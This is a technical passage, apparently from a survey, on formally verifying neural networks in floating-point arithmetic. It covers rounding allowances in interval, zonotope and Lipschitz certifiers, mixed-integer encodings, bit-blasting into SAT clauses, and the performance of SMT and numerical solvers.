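Splitting the input range, as in branch and bound, tightens intervals that are loose because they ignore dependence between values. For the two-neuron network ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) with x between 0 and 1, plain intervals give a lower bound of 0, although the output is always 1. On a piece of width 0.1, the lower bound rises to 0.9, and narrower pieces bring it closer to 1.

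Splitting does not remove the allowance for rounding. Even if x is exactly 0.4375, the sum 1.6875 is not a toy number, so outward rounding gives [1.5, 1.75] and then [0.25, 0.5] again. Intervals that round to nearest reproduce the execution exactly at a single input, so a verifier that used them and split far enough would eventually settle any property. This is infeasible for images. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) count 3³⁰⁷² small colour photographs within one brightness step of a given one in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, and float32 inputs are far more numerous.

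### Zonotopes and polyhedra with rounding terms

Better enclosures keep track of dependence. A zonotope writes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. The input of the three-term neuron becomes x = 0.4375 + 0.0625ε₁. Toy numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.25 apart, so rounding 1.25 + x introduces an error of at most 0.125. A verifier can represent it with a new unknown:

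s = 1.6875 + 0.0625ε₁ + 0.125ε₂.

If the network later subtracted x, the ε₁ terms would correctly cancel and 0.125ε₂ would remain. The zonotope thus removes the looseness of plain intervals while still accounting for the rounding error.

*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, presents DeepZ, which uses zonotopes, as sound with respect to floating-point arithmetic. The same group's *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* presents DeepPoly, which combines intervals with polyhedra, sets described by linear inequalities. DeepPoly gives each neuron a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons. To find a neuron's range, it replaces the earlier neurons in these formulas with their own bounds, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. Terms that cancel in real arithmetic also cancel here, which makes the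 bounds tight. But the processor running the network does not carry out these cancellations, so the verifier must add an allowance for the rounding errors they would hide.

GPUPoly, the version of DeepPoly that Müller and colleagues wrote for graphics processors, bounds both its own rounding and the network's. It uses intervals as the coefficients of its linear bounds and rounds them outwards to cover the rounding in its own calculations. It also moves the terms of every sum outwards to the next floating-point number, which covers the network's rounding. This doubles the memory it needs, more than doubles the number of operations, and prevents it from using standard matrix-multiplication libraries.

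Even so, GPUPoly is fast enough to scale to large networks while accounting for rounding. Müller and colleagues report proving robustness for a 34-layer network with about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds. On a CIFAR-10 network with 230,000 neurons, GPUPoly certified 2,838 of the 4,615 correctly classified test images, while CR-IBP, a competing GPU method that ignores rounding, certified 1,672.

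However, the certificate applies only to one number format. Murray examined GPUPoly's code and found that the outward step always matches the precision in which the tool calculates, so an analysis certifies only executions in its own precision. ERAN, the ETH Zurich toolkit that includes GPUPoly, always runs the analysis in float64. Someone who verifies a float32 network with the default settings therefore gets a certificate for a more precise execution than the one they will deploy.

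PyRAT also rounds outwards, but for a different purpose. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) defines the network by its real-number operations and chooses "the most pessimistic rounding for each operation" so that the computed range contains the real-number result. PyRAT's developers therefore use floating-point soundness to mean that the tool's own rounding cannot invalidate a proof about the real-number model. The proof does not cover the network's floating-point execution. Users can switch off the outward rounding for speed.

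Researchers disagree about whether DeepZ and DeepPoly are sound for a network's floating-point execution. Murray lists both as sound. Szász and colleagues consider the full-precision model the wrong target and write that the sound verifiers proposed so far bound only that model.

| Tool | What its bounds contain |
|---|---|
| DeepZ and DeepPoly | The real result; whether they also contain the computed one is disputed |
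| GPUPoly | Both, if the network runs in the precision of the analysis |
| PyRAT | The real result |

### A Lipschitz certificate with a rounding allowance

The Lipschitz check m̂(x) > Lε compares the computed margin at x with the most the margin could change within radius ε in real arithmetic. Murray's certifier adds an allowance for rounding to this check.

A larger L cannot replace this allowance, because rounding makes the output jump. In the three-term neuron the jump was only four times the exact change, but in float32 the ratio can be far larger. For example, the one-line program 1 + x has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in real arithmetic. In float32, the sum at x = 2⁻²⁴ is a tie and rounds to 1. At the next float32 input, which is larger by only 2⁻⁴⁷, the sum rounds up to 1 + 2⁻²³. The output has moved 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as far as the input. Some constant is always large enough,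 because there are finitely many float32 inputs, but one this large would certify nothing useful.

Murray instead bounds how far the computed outputs can stray from the exact ones, for every input within ε of x. The bound uses lengths of whole vectors rather than individual neurons. Let ‖v‖ be the Euclidean length of a vector v, and let ‖W‖ be the spectral norm of a matrix, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Let |W| be the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. For each layer ℓ, the certifier computes a radius r, which bounds the length of the exact output vector, and a deviation D, which bounds the distance between the exact and the computed vector. In a ReLU network they follow

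r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε, and rₗ = ‖Wₗ‖ rₗ₋₁ + ‖bₗ‖,

D₀ = 0, and Dₗ = (‖Wₗ‖ + κ‖|Wₗ|‖) Dₗ₋₁ + κ‖|Wₗ|‖ rₗ₋₁ + u‖bₗ‖ + t.

Here κ = (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 for a layer with n inputs, and t is a tiny term that accounts for subnormal products. D starts at zero because every input the network receives is already a floating-point number. The first part of the formula for D carries forward the error from the previous layer, and the rest accounts for the layer's own rounding error.

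Errors from earlier layers grow by a factor of roughly ‖W‖ per layer, because κ is small in float32. The spectral norm ‖W‖ depends on the signs of the weights, so using it avoids much of the growth in the example with weights of ±0.1. Only the new rounding errors in each layer depend on ‖|W|‖, which does not depend on their signs.

None of this is valid if a number overflows, so the certifier first checks every layer for overflow. It bounds the largest single product and the sum of the absolute values of all products in a neuron. It then adds the allowances for rounding and the bias, and requires the totals to stay below the largest finite number. The check for each layer uses the deviation calculated for the previous layer, so the certifier does both calculations layer by layer.

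The final step compares the computed margin at x with the computed margin at any other input x′ in the ball. The certifier cannot apply L to the computed margins directly, so the argument makes a detour through real arithmetic. Going from the computed to the exact margin at x costs at most E. Moving from x to x′ in real arithmetic costs at most Lε. Returning to the computed margin at x′ costs at most E′, which has to cover the whole ball. The input is therefore robust if, for every competing class,

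m̂(x) − Lε − E − E′ > 0.

E and E′ come from the deviation of the last hidden layer and the rounding in the output layer. The two classes' scores are rounded independently, so the bound adds their errors without assuming any cancellation.

The worst-case deviation is often much larger than the real one. If users can test the model before deployment, they can run it in float64 at x and measure how far the float32 result is from the float64 result. They can then replace the worst-case deviation at x with the sum of this measurement and the small deviation bound for float64. The float64 run also shows how long the vectors in each layer are, which permits smaller radii for the whole ball. Murray proved that both replacements are valid and checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program.

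### What the allowance costs

The certifier rejected every counterexample Murray had found to certificates based on real arithmetic. It also certified nothing at the standard radii on the three deliberately altered networks. A certifier that rejected everything would pass this test too, so the shares of ordinary test inputs that this one could still certify in float32 are more informative.

| Test set | Real arithmetic | Worst-case allowance | With float64 measurements |
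|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (62 kinds of character) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (47 kinds of character) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

CIFAR-10 lost far more than the others because its input vectors are so long relative to the radius. Rounding errors grow with the norm of the input vector, while the allowance Lε that the certifier already makes grows with the radius. The norm is 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass. On average, the rounding allowance was slightly larger than Lε for CIFAR-10 but only 8 percent of Lε for EMNIST-ByClass. Network size does not explain the difference, since the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same hidden layers and lost only 1.16 percentage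 points.

Width also matters, but less. When Murray widened the hidden layers of the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the loss rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. With measurements in float64, the loss stayed at or below 1.4 points.

Floating-point precision matters most. Allowing for rounding lost no certificates for networks that run in float64, but in float16 the certifier proved nothing. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds 3,072 products, and 3,072 times the float16 unit roundoff is 1.5. That makes κ about 3.5, so the allowance for rounding can be larger than the values.

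The method also requires an activation function that does not round, which allows ReLU but excludes sigmoid and tanh. The arithmetic must follow IEEE 754, although a variant with a larger h covers software that replaces subnormal results with zero. Murray tested only fully connected networks.

Murray then compared the certifier with GPUPoly on the five image networks. GPUPoly's float32 analysis certified almost nothing on four of them, largely because its float32 calculations lost too much precision. Murray therefore built a more favourable version that calculates in float64 but widens each product by the float32 rounding error. The table shows verified robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that a tool certifies and the network classifies correctly.

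| Test set | Murray, real | Murray, float32 with measurements | GPUPoly, real | GPUPoly, favourable float32 version | GPUPoly, original float32 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

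The clearest case is CIFAR-10, where GPUPoly starts with tighter real-arithmetic bounds but loses more than nine tenths of its verified accuracy once it allows for float32 rounding. It attaches an allowance to every product in its analysis, and these allowances multiply as it substitutes one layer into another. Murray's allowance is a single number subtracted from the margin. It also takes less time to compute, at 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, compared with 92 to 547 milliseconds for the favourable version of GPUPoly on a data-centre graphics card.

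Two details of the comparison favour GPUPoly. It had to certify a smaller set of inputs, a box that fits inside Murray's ball, and the modified version does not count the full float32 error for additions. The choice of networks, however, favours Murray's method. All five were trained to keep their Lipschitz constants low, which suits that method, and none had convolutional layers. The results show that GPUPoly's allowances can dominate its bounds on networks of this kind, but not that Murray's method would do better on the convolutional networks for which Müller and colleagues designed GPUPoly.

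### Rounding as linear inequalities

A mixed-integer program can include an allowance for rounding without any extra whole-number variables. After a ReLU, every value zⱼ is at least zero. By the dot-product bound, the processor in effect replaces each weight wⱼ by a slightly different one, which differs from it by at most γ|wⱼ|. Apart from the tiny term for subnormal products, the computed sum a therefore satisfies

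Σ (wⱼ − γ|wⱼ|) zⱼ ≤ a ≤ Σ (wⱼ + γ|wⱼ|) zⱼ.

The weights and γ are constants, so both inequalities are linear. The sum can include the bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. The usual four ReLU inequalities then apply to a instead of the exact sum.

With these constraints, the solver searches for the worst input and the worst rounding errors together. If it proves that the margin stays positive, the execution is safe, as long as the solver's own arithmetic is reliable. If it finds a violation, that violation may depend on a combination of rounding errors that no processor would produce, so a solver that is complete for the widened model can still be incomplete for the execution. The user has to run the network on that input to check whether the violation is real.

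Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, follow this general strategy in their tool FMIPVerify. They approximate floating-point arithmetic with intervals of real numbers, which turns the network into one that computes with intervals, and then formulate the resulting problem exactly as a mixed-integer program. They report that FMIPVerify is significantly better at verifying floating-point ReLU networks than MIPVerify, the complete verifier for which Jia and Rinard found false certificates.

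The evidence so far concerns very small networks. According to Murray, the tests of FMIPVerify used MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's. The extra inequalities add little computation, but the solver must still handle the usual number of ReLU cases. The allowance for rounding also makes more ReLUs ambiguous, because a neuron whose exact input is just above zero may have a computed input below zero.

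### What intervals could prove in principle

All of these methods fail to prove some true properties. This limitation may be inherent in interval analysis, or it may depend on the network. *Floating-Point Neural Networks are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary networks classify over 99 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the best provably robust ones stay below 63 percent.

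Floating-point arithmetic provably imposes no such limit. For any function on inputs between −1 and 1, there is a floating-point network that exactly computes the function's values rounded to the chosen format. For every box of inputs, simple interval analysis of that network returns the exact minimum and maximum of the rounded function on the box. It follows that for any robust classifier, there is a network that makes the same predictions and that interval analysis can prove robust.

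The corresponding theorem for real arithmetic is weaker. It covers only continuous functions and guarantees intervals arbitrarily close to the right ones, not exact ones. Exact intervals are possible in floating-point arithmetic because a format contains finitely many numbers. In their proof, Hwang and colleagues build small networks in which rounding collapses all inputs below a threshold to one value and all inputs above it to another. They combine these networks into detectors for boxes of inputs, and combine the detectors into the desired function. Rounding can also replace the activation function, so a network without ReLUs, which would be linear over the reals, can represent any function in this setting.

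The theorem requires the network to round to nearest, with ties to even, and to add from left to right. The format needs at least five exponent bits and three fraction bits, and there is also an upper limit on fraction bits. Float16, float32, float64 and bfloat16 (a 16-bit format common in machine learning) all qualify. The activation function must satisfy some mild conditions, and Hwang and colleagues show that ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several others meet them when correctly rounded. The verifier's intervals must also round to nearest, like the second row of the table for the three-term neuron. These intervals contain the computed outputs but need not contain the exact ones.

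The theorem shows that certain networks exist, but it does not help verify a network that has already been trained. The networks may also be too large to be practical, because reproducing an arbitrary function takes roughly as many parameters as the function has possible inputs, and a single float32 input between −1 and 1 can take about two billion values. Still, the theorem rules out one explanation for the poor accuracy of provably robust networks. If a robust and accurate classifier exists, then some network matches it and is easy to verify, even with rounding and the imprecision of intervals.

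## How is a floating-point operation translated into Boolean logic?

Error bounds leave some true properties unproved. Bit-blasting avoids this by describing every rounded result exactly. A processor computes sums and products with a circuit of logic gates, and a verifier can encode a similar circuit as a Boolean formula for a SAT solver. However, a single float32 multiplication takes thousands of constraints.

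### An adder, step by step

*Building Better Bit-Blasting for Floating-Point Problems* (Brain, Schanda and Sun, 2019) describes the classical floating-point unit as a four-stage pipeline of unpack, operate, round and pack. For addition, the operate stage must also align the two numbers. The table traces the first addition in the three-term neuron, 1.25 + 0.375 in the toy format.

| Step | What the circuit does | Result |
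|---|---|---|
| Unpack | Separates sign, exponent and significand, and restores the leading 1 | 0 011 01 becomes +1.01 × 2⁰; 0 001 10 becomes +1.10 × 2⁻² |
| Compare exponents | Subtracts the smaller exponent from the larger | 0 − (−2) = 2 |
| Shift | Moves the smaller number's significand right by that many places | 1.10 becomes 0.0110 |
| Add | Adds the significands | 1.0100 + 0.0110 = 1.1010 |
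| Normalise | Moves the leading 1 to just before the point and adjusts the exponent | Already there |
| Round | Keeps three bits | 1.1010 is a tie and becomes 1.10 |
| Handle special values | Overrides the result for infinities, NaN and overflow | Not needed |
| Repack | Removes the leading 1 and reassembles the fields | 0 011 10, which is 1.5 |

The rounding step needs only three bits of information. L is the last bit the circuit keeps, the *guard bit* G is the first bit it drops, and the *sticky bit* S is 1 if any later dropped bit is 1. Under round-to-nearest with ties to even, the circuit rounds up exactly when

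G and (S or L).

In 1.1010, the kept part is 1.10, so L = 0, G = 1 and S = 0, and the circuit rounds down. At x = 0.4375, the sum is 1.1011, so S = 1 and the circuit rounds up to 1.11, or 1.75. This change in the sticky bit makes the neuron's output jump from 0.25 to 0.5 between neighbouring inputs.

The neuron's second step, 1.5 − 1.25, uses the normaliser. Subtracting the significands in binary gives 1.10 − 1.01 = 0.01, whose leading 1 is two places too far to the right. The circuit shifts the result two places left and lowers the exponent by two, which gives 1.00 × 2⁻² = 0.25. Brain and colleagues note that such cancellation is rare but has a disproportionate effect on the design of adders, because the circuit has to find the leading 1 before it can shift.

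A program can skip the steps that an input does not need, but a Boolean formula has to cover all inputs at once, so it encodes every case and selects the right result at the end. The shifter, for example, has stages that shift by one place, two places, four places and so on, and every bit at each stage depends on whether that stage's shift is switched on. Each of the two operands can also belong to any of five classes (normal, subnormal, zero, infinity and NaN), and there are five rounding modes, so treating each combination separately would split a single addition into 125 cases.

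### From gates to clauses

Most SAT solvers take a list of *clauses* as input. A clause is a set of variables and negated variables, at least one of which must be true. The standard conversion, the Tseitin transformation, introduces a new variable for the output of each gate and adds clauses that tie it to the gate's inputs. The rounding rule has two gates, so it gets two new variables, t for "S or L" and r for "round up", and becomes six clauses.

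| Gate | Clauses |
|---|---|
| t = S or L | (t or not S), (t or not L), (not t or S or L) |
| r = G and t | (not r or G), (not r or t), (r or not G or not t) |

For the tie above, G is true and S and L are false. The third clause then forces t to be false, and the fifth forces r to be false, so the circuit does not round up. The solver can also use the clauses to work backwards from a forbidden output towards the inputs that might cause it. For example, if it has already established that r is true, the fourth and fifth clauses force both G and t to be true.

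The extra variables keep the formula's size proportional to the circuit's. Without them, each output bit would have to be written in terms of the input bits alone, and such expressions can grow exponentially.

Binary addition uses one *full adder* per column, which adds two digits and the carry from the column to its right. The sum digit is 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, a rule that takes eight clauses to encode. The carry to the next column is 1 if at least two of them are 1, which takes six clauses. The toy addition 10100 + 00110 = 11010 has five columns, so it needs at most 70 clauses, not counting the shifters and the rounding. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a verifier for C programs, a complete float64 addition takes thousands of clauses.

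### Why multiplication dominates

Floating-point multiplication is conceptually simpler than addition because the circuit doesn't have to align the significands first. It multiplies them, adds the exponents and rounds. For 1.25 × 1.5 in the toy format, the significands are 1.01 and 1.10 in binary, and long multiplication gives 1.1110, or 1.875 in decimal. This is another tie, but now the last kept bit is 1, so the circuit rounds up to 2.

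The long multiplication requires the most gates. It multiplies every bit of one significand by every bit of the other, so for two n-bit significands it starts with n² one-bit products, each computed by an AND gate.

| Format | Significant bits | One-bit products |
|---|---|---|
| Toy | 3 | 9 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 64 |
| float16 | 11 | 121 |
| float32 | 24 | 576 |
| float64 | 53 | 2,809 |

The circuit then adds the bit products. In float32 they form 24 rows of 24 bits, and adding the rows one after another takes 23 × 24 = 552 full adders. At 14 clauses per full adder and three per "and" gate, multiplying the significands takes about 9,500 clauses. By the same kind of count, a complete float32 addition, including its shifters and comparisons, takes roughly 2,500.

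Besides their size, these formulas are difficult because a bit near the middle of a product depends on nearly every bit of both operands, so guessing a few of those bits determines very little. Niemetz, Preiner and Zohar report in *Scalable Bit-Blasting with Abstractions* that bit-blasted arithmetic can run into scaling problems even at 32 bits.

Multiplication takes a smaller circuit in a trained neural network because the weights are constants. Each 0 bit in a weight gives a row of zeros, and each 1 bit gives a shifted copy of the input, so the circuit needs none of the 576 "and" gates and only has to add the shifted copies. A typical float32 weight has 12 or 13 ones in its significand, which leaves about 276 full adders, half the original number. A weight that is a power of two needs none. An encoder can also use subtraction. For example, computing 0.875x as x − 0.125x takes one subtraction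 instead of two additions.

However, fixed weights do not remove the rounding after each product. They also do not simplify the additions that follow, because both numbers being added depend on the network's input.

A layer of 50 neurons with 50 inputs each, the size of a hidden layer in the ACAS Xu networks, performs 2,500 multiplications and, counting the biases, 2,500 additions. The table gives approximate clause counts for float32 with textbook circuits. A real solver would produce different counts because it builds and simplifies its circuits in its own way.

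| Operation | Clauses each | Number in the layer | Total clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by a known weight, with rounding | 4,500 | 2,500 | 11 million |
| Addition | 2,500 | 2,500 | 6 million |
| ReLU | under 100 | 50 | under 5,000 |

Encoding one small layer takes about 17 million clauses and 3 million variables. Niemetz and colleagues write that SAT solvers can usually handle formulas with millions of variables, so size alone does not rule out this encoding, but a network has several such layers, and the property being verified links them all.

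At the level of bits, a ReLU only has to set the number to zero when its sign bit is 1 (last row), and nearly all of the difficulty lies in the sums and products. In real-number verification, by contrast, the ReLUs are the hard part.

Lower precision makes the circuit much smaller. Multiplying by a typical bfloat16 weight takes about 28 full adders, a tenth as many as in float32. Networks that use small integers also avoid the shifting and normalising.

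### A standard language for floating-point queries

Users usually write the query in SMT-LIB, the common input language of SMT solvers, rather than build these circuits themselves. SMT-LIB includes a theory of floating-point arithmetic. *An Automatable Formal Semantics for IEEE-754 Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Brain, Tinelli and colleagues, 2015) sets out the theory's mathematical definitions.

A floating-point type in SMT-LIB has two parameters, the number of exponent bits and the number of significant bits. The toy format is type (3, 3) and float32 is type (8, 24). Every operation that can round takes the rounding mode as an argument. With the constants written as decimals for readability, the left-to-right neuron is

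fp.add RNE (fp.add RNE 1.25 x) −1.25,

where RNE stands for "round to nearest, ties to even". Writing RNA instead selects ties away from zero. The brackets fix the order of the additions.

The theory also distinguishes a separate multiplication and addition, which round twice, from a fused multiply-add, which rounds once. Many processors offer both, so a user verifying a particular execution has to know which one the compiled network uses. The theory has no operation for a whole dot product, so the query for a layer with 2,500 weights has to include each step separately.

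The theory's comparison fp.eq follows IEEE 754, so it treats +0 and −0 as equal and NaN as different from itself. A query that uses it to check whether two versions of a network always give the same output would report a difference whenever both return NaN, unless the user adds an exception.

### Through bit-vectors to bits

Most solvers now translate each floating-point operation into bit-vector operations and then into gates, although they could translate it into gates directly. In the bit-vector formula, a significand is a single 24-bit object, and the formula can contain terms such as "add these two 27-bit numbers" or "shift this number right by d places".

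SymFPU, the library that Brain and colleagues wrote for this step, differs from a hardware design because a circuit that is fast on a chip does not necessarily make a formula that is easy to solve. Hardware packs every result back into the standard layout, whereas SymFPU keeps numbers unpacked through a whole chain of operations. This removes the repacking and unpacking between two additions, for example. SymFPU also stores infinity, NaN and zero as separate flags, and when one of these is set the solver can ignore the rest of the calculation. Finally, it shifts subnormal numbers so that every significand starts with a 1. Most roundings then don't need a search for the leading 1, which would make the formula harder to solve.

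The library can also give the solver redundant facts. For instance, the exponent of the sum of two positive numbers is always that of the larger number or one more. The circuit already implies this, but a SAT solver might take a long time to derive it from the individual gates.

Bitwuzla, an SMT solver from Stanford University, first uses SymFPU to translate floating-point operations into a bit-vector formula. Niemetz and Preiner (2023), in *Bitwuzla*, call this step word-blasting. The solver then simplifies the formula, turns it into a circuit made only of "and" and "not" gates, simplifies the circuit, and converts it into clauses for the SAT solver CaDiCaL.

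Niemetz and Preiner make clear that Bitwuzla's "native" floating-point support also translates operations into bits. *ESBMC*, a survey, presents the native support of solvers such as Bitwuzla as an alternative to bit-blasting and reports that it is faster and produces smaller formulas. Where ESBMC runs faster with Bitwuzla, the reason is probably a better encoding and more simplification during the translation.

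The complete translation is sound and complete for the execution that the query describes. Every assignment that satisfies the clauses gives the bits of an input and of each intermediate result in a possible run. If no such assignment exists, no input violates the property. Otherwise, the user can read the violating input from the assignment and run the network on it. The number of assignments is finite, so the search always ends in principle, although it may run out of time or memory first.

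A proof of this kind does not cover another execution, such as one that adds the same terms in a different order. The guarantee also depends on a correct encoding, and floating-point encodings are easy to get wrong. When Brain and colleagues tested SymFPU against other solvers and independent reference results, they found tens of thousands of incorrect answers, caused by hundreds of bugs across the existing solvers.

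### How fast the solvers are

In 2019, Brain and colleagues compared nine solver configurations on eleven collections of problems, mostly with a limit of one minute per problem. With SymFPU, the solver CVC4 came first in all but two collections. One exception was a collection designed to be hard for bit-blasting, where a version of the solver MathSAT that reasons with intervals solved 69 percent of the problems, CVC4 61 percent and Z3 33 percent. Together, the solvers solved 89 percent, so different solvers succeeded on different problems. Brain and colleagues concluded that the quality of an implementation can matter more than the choice of technique.

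Bit-level solvers still lead in SMT-COMP (2025), the annual competition for SMT solvers, which gave entrants 20 minutes for each of 275 problems in pure floating-point arithmetic. None of the three leading solvers gave a wrong answer.

| Solver | Main technique | Solved in 20 minutes | Solved in 24 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitwuzla | Bits | 255 | 197 |
| COLIBRI | Intervals | 232 | 220 |
| cvc5 (successor of CVC4) | Bits | 230 | 158 |

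SMT-COMP's *FPArith (Single Query Track)* (2025) reports that Bitwuzla solved 1,751 of 1,849 problems in the wider division, which also includes problems that mix floating-point numbers with other types of data.

Most of these benchmarks come from conventional software or from tests of the solvers themselves, so scores above 90 percent do not necessarily show that exact floating-point reasoning is close to a solved problem. *Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic* (Vinayakumar, 2026) studies a case much closer to a neuron. MXFP4 is a machine-learning format in which blocks of 32 four-bit numbers share one power-of-two scale factor. A compiler can scale the numbers before it computes a dot product or scale the result afterwards. The two methods are equal in real arithmetic but can differ in float32 because of overflow or underflow. Vinayakumar asked solvers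 to prove that they agree within a safe range of scale factors.

| Products in the sum | Bitwuzla | Z3 | cvc5 | cvc5, integer encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 seconds | 21 minutes | Over 1 hour | 0.5 seconds |
| 4 | 8 minutes | Not run | Over 1 hour | 0.9 seconds |
| 8 | Over 19 hours | Not run | Not run | 5 seconds |

Bitwuzla took 35 times as long with four products as with two, and at least 139 times as long with eight as with four. At that rate, a neuron with 50 inputs would take impractically long. This comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty for neural networks, since both vectors can vary and the query concerns two programs at once, whereas a network has fixed weights and the property may hold by a comfortable margin.

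The last column shows that the encoding, rather than the question itself, causes the difficulty. The four-bit numbers have at most two significant bits and the scales are powers of two, so almost none of the float32 operations require rounding. Vinayakumar could therefore represent each value as a whole number times a shared power of two, with extra conditions for overflow and for rounding in the subnormal range. This encoding is also exact, but it keeps each addition as a single operation. It would not work for ordinary float32 weights, whose products nearly always require rounding.

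### Intervals with clause learning

COLIBRI is also exact, but it is faster on easy problems because its variables hold ranges of floating-point numbers instead of single bits. *Numeric Bounds Analysis with Conflict-Driven Learning* (D'Silva, Haller and colleagues) combined such ranges with the architecture of a SAT solver, and *Deciding Floating-Point Logic with Systematic Abstraction* (Haller, Griggio and colleagues) developed the idea into a procedure for floating-point formulas in general.

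The solver passes intervals through the formula using the network's own rounding. When this stops narrowing the intervals, it tries a smaller interval for some variable, as a SAT solver tries a value for a bit. If that leads to a contradiction, the solver looks for a more general reason for the contradiction and adds a constraint to rule it out.

Suppose the solver is looking for a violation of "output at least 0.3125" in the three-term neuron, which in the toy format means an output of 0.25 or less. It tries x = 0.5 and gets an output of 0.5, which is too large. Rounded addition never gives a smaller result when an input grows, and x = 0.4375 already gives 0.5, so the solver can exclude every x from 0.4375 upwards instead of only 0.5. The only input left is 0.375, which is a violation. In float32, one such step can remove millions of inputs.

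This method can both prove safety and find violations, because the intervals become exact once they shrink to a single input. It works well on problems that Brain and colleagues call "large but easy". Like other interval methods, it works less well when many quantities depend on one another, which makes it a poor fit for neural networks, where every neuron in a layer depends on the same inputs. COLIBRI reduces the problem by also tracking differences between variables.

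### Expanding an operation only when needed

A solver can also start with a simplified formula and add detail where needed. Niemetz and colleagues built such a method into Bitwuzla, which replaces each wide multiplication x·s with a new variable t that can take any value, then solves the much smaller resulting formula.

The new formula allows every solution of the original, as well as others. If it has no solution, neither does the original, so safety is proved. If it has a solution, the solver checks whether t equals x·s. If not, the violation is spurious, and the solver adds a fact about multiplication that excludes it. For example, if the solution contains 3 × 6 = 1, the solver can add the rule that a product is odd only when both factors are odd, which also excludes many other mistakes.

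Niemetz and colleagues wrote some of these rules by hand and used a solver to discover others. For four-bit numbers, the rules together exclude 94 percent of wrong products. If no rule applies, the solver adds individual facts, such as "if x = 3 and s = 6, then t = 18". It adds at most four such facts for a 32-bit product, then expands the multiplication into bits. The method is therefore as complete as ordinary bit-blasting, and it can save most of the work if the proof needs only a few simple facts.

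The same principle applies to the first sum in the three-term neuron. If s could be any number, the solver might return s = 0 and an output of −1.25, which no run produces. Adding the fact that 1.25 plus a positive number never rounds to less than 1.25 is enough to prove that the output is not negative, without encoding any of the adder's bits. The property "output at least 0.3125" depends on the exact rounding, so the solver has to expand the addition, and it then finds the violation at x = 0.375.

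Bitwuzla does not replace additions in this way, because expanding them immediately was faster in preliminary tests. This limits how much the method can help with neural networks, because multiplications by known weights have already become sums of shifted copies, and the additions between them remain at full size.

The idea of simplifying first predates Bitwuzla. *Mixed abstractions for floating-point arithmetic* (Brillout, Kroening and Wahl, 2009) combined formulas that allow more behaviours than the exact formula with formulas that allow fewer. A formula that allows fewer can miss violations, but any violation it contains is genuine. The procedure moves between the two kinds and refines them, so it can either find a violation or prove that none exists, and it remains sound and complete.

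### Searching numerically for a violation

A solver that only needs to find a violation can evaluate the formula on candidate inputs instead of translating its operations into Boolean logic. It measures how far each input is from satisfying the formula. A constraint y ≤ c gets a penalty of zero when it holds and (y − c)² otherwise. The solver adds the penalties of all constraints that must hold together, and any input with a total penalty of zero is a solution.

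*Scalable Floating-Point Satisfiability via Staged Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) presents StageSAT, a solver of this kind that increases its precision in three stages. *Accelerating Floating-Point Satisfiability Solving via Gradient Normalization* (Zhang, 2026) presents StageSAT's successor, GradSAT, which first treats the variables as real numbers and follows the slope of the penalty downhill on a graphics processor. It reweights the constraints as it goes so that a few with steep slopes do not dominate. It then searches neighbouring floating-point numbers with exact rounding and checks any solution it finds.

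The three-term neuron shows why GradSAT needs the second part. Over the real numbers the neuron's output equals x, so the penalty for "output at most 0.25" is smallest at x = 0.375, where it is 0.125² ≈ 0.016. The first part therefore reaches the right input but finds no solution, because the penalty is still above zero. When GradSAT evaluates the neuron at that input with floating-point rounding, the output becomes 0.25 and the penalty becomes zero.

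GradSAT can return "sat", return "unsat-guess" or time out. A "sat" result is a confirmed violation. "Unsat-guess" means that the penalty stopped falling before it reached zero. This does not prove safety, because the search may have missed the right input, so for a verifier it is equivalent to "unknown". The next table gives Zhang's results on 49 large formulas, 26 with a solution and 23 without, with a limit of 20 minutes per formula.

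| Solver | Solutions found, of 26 | Proofs that none exists, of 23 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSAT | 24 | 0 (21 guesses) | 9 seconds |
| StageSAT | 24 | 0 (21 guesses) | 15 seconds |
| Bitwuzla | 19 | 20 | 170 seconds |
| cvc5 | 19 | 17 | 270 seconds |
| MathSAT | 12 | 14 | 581 seconds |
| Z3 | 10 | 6 | Over 20 minutes |

Zhang counts 45 of the 49 problems as solved by GradSAT and 39 by Bitwuzla, but 21 of GradSAT's 45 answers are guesses. None of the guesses contradicted an exact solver, so they were useful predictions on this collection, but they cannot support a certificate. Bitwuzla is the stronger tool when the property is true. Numerical search and exact solving are easy to combine. *parSAT* (2025) describes a tool that runs several numerical searches in parallel and can work alongside an exact SMT solver, which supplies the proofs that the searches cannot.

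## How are integer and fixed-point networks modelled exactly?

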